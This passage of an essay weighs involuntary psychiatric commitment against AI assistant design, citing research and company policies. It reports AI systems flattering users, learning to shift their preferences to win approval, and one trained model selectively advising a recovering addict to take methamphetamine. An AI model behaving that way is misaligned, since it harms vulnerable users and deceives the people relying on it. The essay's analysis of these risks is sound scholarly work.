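In the real data, commitment raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%. It raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from a base of 1.1%, or roughly one extra death for every 100 borderline patients committed. Emanuel and colleagues found that commitment also reduced employment and earnings, and increased shelter use among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year. Someone can lose a job by spending a week on a ward, and the researchers found no sign that commitment led to much more treatment afterwards.

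The method cannot show whether commitment helps patients whom every doctor would commit, because no similar patients were released for comparison. For example, commitment may well save the life of a woman whom police pulled off a bridge an hour earlier. According to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, borderline cases made up about 40% of the people committed in the county. Doctors there committed 78% of the people they evaluated, so a patient who is borderline in Pittsburgh might clearly qualify for release in a county where doctors commit fewer people. The sample covered only first evaluations of adults under 65, and the paper is still preliminary.

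If the result holds up, Allegheny County has a reason to commit fewer people, starting with the patients its doctors disagree about. The result applies to the manic man only if he is one of those patients. To find out, his hospital could ask three doctors to read his notes separately and see whether any would have let him go home.

### A check that can change the next decision

In Pennsylvania, a single emergency doctor can commit a patient for up to five days. To hold the patient longer, the hospital has to ask a court, which can add 20 days, and later extensions can last 90 or 180. About 63% of the holds in the study ended within the first five days. A time limit is useful because it requires the hospital to justify continuing the hold, rather than leaving the patient to find a way to end it.

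The reviewer should not work for the hospital. The dissenting judges in Harper's case objected that the committee members worked for the prison. In Allegheny County, a magistrate granted 73% of the hospitals' requests for longer detention. That figure alone does not show whether the magistrate was careful, because even a court that grants nearly every request may be approving them without scrutiny or may be seeing only strong cases. A better test is whether the patients the court releases come to harm.

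A reviewer also needs something definite to check. Before the first injection, the man's psychiatrist could record why she thinks he cannot decide, which milder measures she has tried, and what she expects. For example, she might write that he has a 30% chance of losing his home within six months without treatment, that he should be sleeping six hours a night within three weeks if the drug works, and that he has a 60% chance of approving of the injection a year from now. If he is still awake all night after three weeks, she has to explain why she should continue.

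Her forecast about the house is harder to test, because nobody will see what would have happened without treatment. The hospital has to learn from patients who went untreated. Suppose courts release 50 patients whose risk of serious harm the hospital had estimated at 30%. If the forecasts are right, about 15 should come to harm. If only five do, chance is a poor explanation, since a true risk of 30% would produce five or fewer cases less than one time in a thousand. A rule could then require the hospital to treat its 30% forecasts as 10% until they improve. Under the illustrative rule above, that change would reduce the break-even autonomy weight from 6 to 1, so the hospital would have to release most of the patients it now treats at that level of risk.

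But the courts may have released the 50 safest patients, so the forecasts could still be right about the rest. Comparing strict and lenient doctors would avoid this problem, but it takes thousands of cases, so hospitals would have to pool their records. A few releases prove very little, because even if a hospital correctly forecasts a 30% risk of harm for each of five released patients, there is a 17% chance that none of them will come to harm.

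Hospitals should write the rule for changing the commitment threshold before they see the results, and the rule should let them either raise or lower it. In 2012, a man with a mental illness opened fire in a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Doctors had been considering whether to evaluate him for commitment again, and Emanuel and colleagues have no doubt that the shooting affected later decisions about borderline patients. The public hears about it when a hospital releases someone who then kills, but when a hospital detains someone who would have been fine, he may lose his job and nobody can prove that the detention was unnecessary.

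The man's answers should also affect what happens to him next time. A year later, he might say that the bank was right to hold the money but that he would rather have risked the rest of the episode than have nurses hold him down. If so, his psychiatrist should help him put that in writing while he is well.

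## Writing the rule for an AI assistant

The manic man might ask an AI assistant to draft an agreement with the stranger while his partner is asleep and the bank is closed. The assistant cannot detain him or medicate him by force. It can write the agreement, argue with him or decline, and if he has given it access to his account, it can also make or delay the payment. A company that trains an assistant is writing one rule for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom are well, whereas a psychiatrist decides about one patient at a time.

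### Why a system can gain by changing what people want

Companies train assistants partly on people's reactions. Someone picks the better of two answers or presses a thumbs-up button, and training makes similar answers more likely. If training counts only approval, it rewards a system for giving people what they want, but also for changing what they want into something easier to provide.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked this out mathematically. The usual model of such training has a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. They let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he then scores each later one at +100.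 Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0, and that the system acts three times:

| Whose preferences count | Show Bob conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

Bob will be converted both by a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment and maximises the total, and by one that counts only his opinion at the end. For the first system, the total from converting him would be zero with two steps instead of three, and each extra step adds another 100. So the further ahead it plans, the more it gains by upsetting Bob at the start. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one after changing. If the changed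 person can be more satisfied on average than the original person ever could, the first kind of system will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he began to doubt them. The paper also adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that scored everything by that ambition would push him into a life he came to dislike, and then keep him there.

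Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help either. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces readers' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed objectionable influence or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they might reach. For Bob, that rules out everything except leaving him alone. It would probably also stop the manic man's assistant from either dissuading or helping him, since he would object now to being talked out of the gift and, when well, to having had help with it.

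Designers also cannot tell from the numbers whether a change is good. The same scores could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Someone has to decide that piano lessons are an acceptable influence and conspiracy theories are not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can avoid such judgements only by accepting very cautious systems.

Their examples are deliberately simple, but an experiment later in 2024 suggests that the problem is real. Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour when that won approval, and in one conversation it advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with most of the others.

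In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than others. Training on ratings could therefore reward the distortion, although this finding does not show that such training caused it.

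### The wrong train

An assistant that never went against a user's stated goal would sometimes fail the user. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets out when going against it is justified. In the paper's example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto the downtown train. Her friend grabs her hand and pulls her off. She is annoyed until he points out her mistake.

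London and Heidari think the friend's action is justified because it meets four conditions:

1. He knows what she would choose if she were well informed and had thought about it, given her own goals and values.
2. She is unaware of a fact that would lead her to choose it.
3. He cannot tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
4. The burden he puts on her does not outweigh the risk to her of missing the better outcome.

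He would have broken the fourth condition if he had injured her or stopped the whole train. This is soft paternalism with an extra requirement that the helper know the person's considered goal.

London and Heidari think such cases are probably rare, and they warn against designing AI systems to be paternalistic. The third condition gives a good reason for the warning. In the train example the doors are about to close, but an assistant in a chat nearly always has time to tell the user what it would otherwise have acted on. If the manic man has overlooked the stranger's two bankruptcies, the assistant can mention them. If it has access to his account, it can hold the payment long enough to ask whether he knows that it can't be reversed.

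The first condition is also hard for an assistant. The friend on the platform knew where she was going, but the assistant may know only what the man has typed tonight, and he probably hasn't mentioned that he spent twenty years paying for his house.

He may also be unable to weigh the facts, and telling him more of them would not fix that. For people who cannot decide for themselves, London and Heidari point to the usual standard for proxies, who try to make the choice the person would have made. But a court or a relative normally becomes someone's proxy through a process that others can challenge, and nobody has appointed the assistant.

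### Who may tell an assistant to look after someone

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI systems to avoid harm and also to support human flourishing, which includes health, purpose, character and close relationships. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have to apply the idea.

They acknowledge that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could push users towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. They would therefore let users and communities decide what the system should aim for. One person might choose an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might ask for one that holds her to her long-term plans. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets her long-term goals for her. They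 also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single company or regulator.

This works best for someone who sets up her assistant in advance. While well, a woman with bipolar disorder could tell it to question any large gift she proposes after three nights without sleep. That is a self-binding directive for software, with the same question of when she can withdraw it. If a withdrawal took effect only after a few days, the software would not have to assess her capacity.

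Consent also does not settle what the assistant should do for people who never open the settings, probably including the manic man. The company has to choose a default for them.

### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

The obvious default is that an assistant may advise people but not manipulate them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to tell the two apart. His argument runs roughly as follows:

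1. People's goals are partly unsettled, and other people's words help to settle them. So manipulation cannot just mean changing someone's goals.
2. We usually say that someone was manipulated if his action traces back to another person's will instead of his own.
3. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes behind it. In fact, every desire has causes, including other people.
4. The better a system understands those causes, the less use it will have for the distinction.

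Byrnes adds that people who become skilled at influencing others rarely stop, and tend to call it inspiration or leadership. He fears an advanced AI with a rule against manipulation might do much the same.

One reader replied that we can explain what is wrong with deception, at least, without appealing to a mysterious free will. If a liar tells someone something false, and that person acts on it in a way that serves the liar's goals, we can describe the wrong entirely in terms of beliefs and preferences. This seems right about lies, but it does not cover an assistant that tells the man only true things, chosen because they will sway him.

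One definition that Byrnes rejects compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what he would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms proposed it in 2024 as a stopgap. Harms said he could not formally separate good influence from bad, so he suggested penalising both. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want.

Harms replied that he meant only a person's basic values. An AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It should not tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much he cares about them, unless it must do so to counteract some other pressure on him. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but said he still did not know how to build so abstract a goal into the kind of AI he studies.

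Harms's distinction is useful, and it would let the assistant mention the stranger's bankruptcies. But the manic man would still be manic if the AI did nothing, so the baseline for comparison includes whatever mania has done to his values. Carroll and colleagues noticed a similar limit in two of their eight objectives, under which an AI would not help people improve on the way their preferences would have developed anyway.

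Another possible definition requires the AI to be indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. It would supply relevant information without selecting it to produce any particular desire. Byrnes stated this idea using a broad account of optimisation from Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020). He thought the definition matched ordinary intuitions well, but rejected it because a good teacher cannot be indifferent. To explain something new and difficult, an AI has to notice where the listener is confused and keep trying until he understands. Changing what someone believes often changes what he wants.

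Some readers suggested ways to fix the idea. One said that the AI should aim to help the person understand the evidence and arguments, but not to bring him to any particular conclusion. Another would let an AI influence people's beliefs about the questions they have asked it, but not plan for what they will do as a result. A third proposed checking whether the AI leads everyone to the same conclusion. An AI set on a conclusion will do that, whereas the result of honest advice should depend on the person receiving it.

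That last test is the easiest to apply. A company could run the same conversation with simulated users who have different values and see whether they all reach the same conclusions. They should all come to accept that the stranger has been bankrupt twice, because it is true, but someone who cares more about generosity than security might reasonably still want to give him something.

Byrnes also criticised Jacob Cannell, who had argued in 2022 that an AI should aim to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they may have. Byrnes thought Cannell had dismissed the problem that those goals can be manipulated. Cannell answered that Byrnes had misread the passage, but he agreed about the problem. He thought manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term options, and that any approach would involve that trade-off, which parents also face.

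Byrnes is writing about a possible future AI built on principles like those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. He wants a definition that would still restrain a system that is much cleverer than its users and has its own aims. A company writing rules for a present-day assistant does not need a definition that strong. It can forbid lies, threats and hidden motives, and let people judge the doubtful cases. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift people's judgement too, which is a reason to include some judges who rarely use the assistant.

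### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should generally err on the side of his autonomy. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is close to the idea of a considered goal.

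OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises every few months. The December 2025 version tells an assistant that sees a conflict between a request and the user's longer-term goals to point it out briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect the user's decision. A section added in October 2025 also tells the assistant to support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging dependence on itself.

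Anthropic's rule against manipulation mainly restricts the methods an assistant may use, while OpenAI's mainly restricts its aims. Anthropic forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. As a check, it adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

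Each rule misses cases that the other partly covers. An assistant with no agenda might flatter the manic man because training rewarded flattery. Or an assistant might try to sell him something using respectable arguments that all favor buying it. Neither rule resolves the problem Byrnes raises, but both would forbid falsely telling the man that the stranger has a criminal record.

Under either set of rules, if the man seemed well, the assistant should voice its doubts about the gift and then help him give away his own half. This doesn't extend to his partner's half, because both companies restrict help with harming other people. But the assistant would know that half of the money belongs to someone else only if he mentioned it.

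### Delusions and suicidal intent

The rules change if a user seems mentally ill. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The section says the assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing baseless beliefs. In one example, a user thinks that passing planes are interfering with his thoughts, and the assistant gently tells him that no aircraft can do this and suggests ways to calm down and get help. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude apps likewise tell Claude not to reinforce beliefs that may come from mania or psychosis. Claude should share its concern openly and can suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts.

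When a user seems suicidal, both companies want the assistant to respond supportively, withhold information about methods and direct the person to human help, such as a crisis line. Anthropic also runs a separate program, called a classifier, that looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of help.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it reported that month, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Both companies have also published scores from their own tests:

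| Company and test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| OpenAI: difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |
| Anthropic: single messages showing suicide or self-harm risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Anthropic: longer conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Anthropic: taking over real conversations partway through | 36% | 70% |

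OpenAI's figures compare two versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025. Anthropic's figures, from a December 2025 post, compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. The companies used different tests, so the scores do not show which assistant is safer. Both chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But a manic man who does not sleep is likely to have long conversations, and Anthropic's scores fall steeply as conversations get longer. OpenAI also admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges.

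Whether a response is correct in these tests is also a matter of opinion. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% measures agreement with the company's standard more than agreement with clinicians in general.

Independent researchers have found weaker performance. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. None of the assistants directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. The assistants were inconsistent on the questions in between.

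The same year, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models with 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion gradually developed. The models offered help or a warning in only about a third of the places where one was appropriate, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the results are better evidence of which situations are difficult than of how well today's assistants handle them.

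### Which thresholds are public

A company that wants its assistant to treat users differently when they may be manic has to decide how strong the signs must be. As with predictions of violence, most alarms will be false if the problem is rare. If 0.07% of users are affected, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, only about 6% of the people it flags will be affected. That is accurate enough for the assistant to ask how someone has been sleeping, but a poor basis for freezing their payments or calling their relatives.

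The companies have published a few of their rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. In August, OpenAI had said that it might tell the police if any user threatened serious physical harm to others, but that it was not then reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. The policy on police reports closely follows Mill's harm principle, but it left out his exception for people who cannot use their judgement.

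Anthropic's constitution gives numbers only as illustrations. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Since January 2026, California law has required companies that run companion chatbots to publish their procedures for suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

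Neither company has published how likely mania or suicide must seem before its assistant changes its behaviour, or how many false alarms it accepts for each person it correctly identifies as at risk. Nor has either quantified the balance between autonomy and wellbeing. An instruction to "generally err" towards autonomy implies an autonomy weight above one, but that weight could be two or fifty.

Anthropic worries that rigid rules can teach a model the wrong lesson, which is a reason to leave such things to judgement. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that does the person no good, may learn to protect itself instead of caring about the user. Companies could also object that publishing a detection threshold would help people stay just below it.

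Both are reasons not to train an assistant on a formula or reveal exactly what sets off a detector. They are much weaker reasons for withholding error rates. A company could report how often its assistant treats healthy people as ill and how often it misses people who are ill, without telling anyone how to avoid detection. It could also publish cases like the manic man's, with the response it wants to each, so that psychiatrists and people who have been manic could say where they think the company is wrong.
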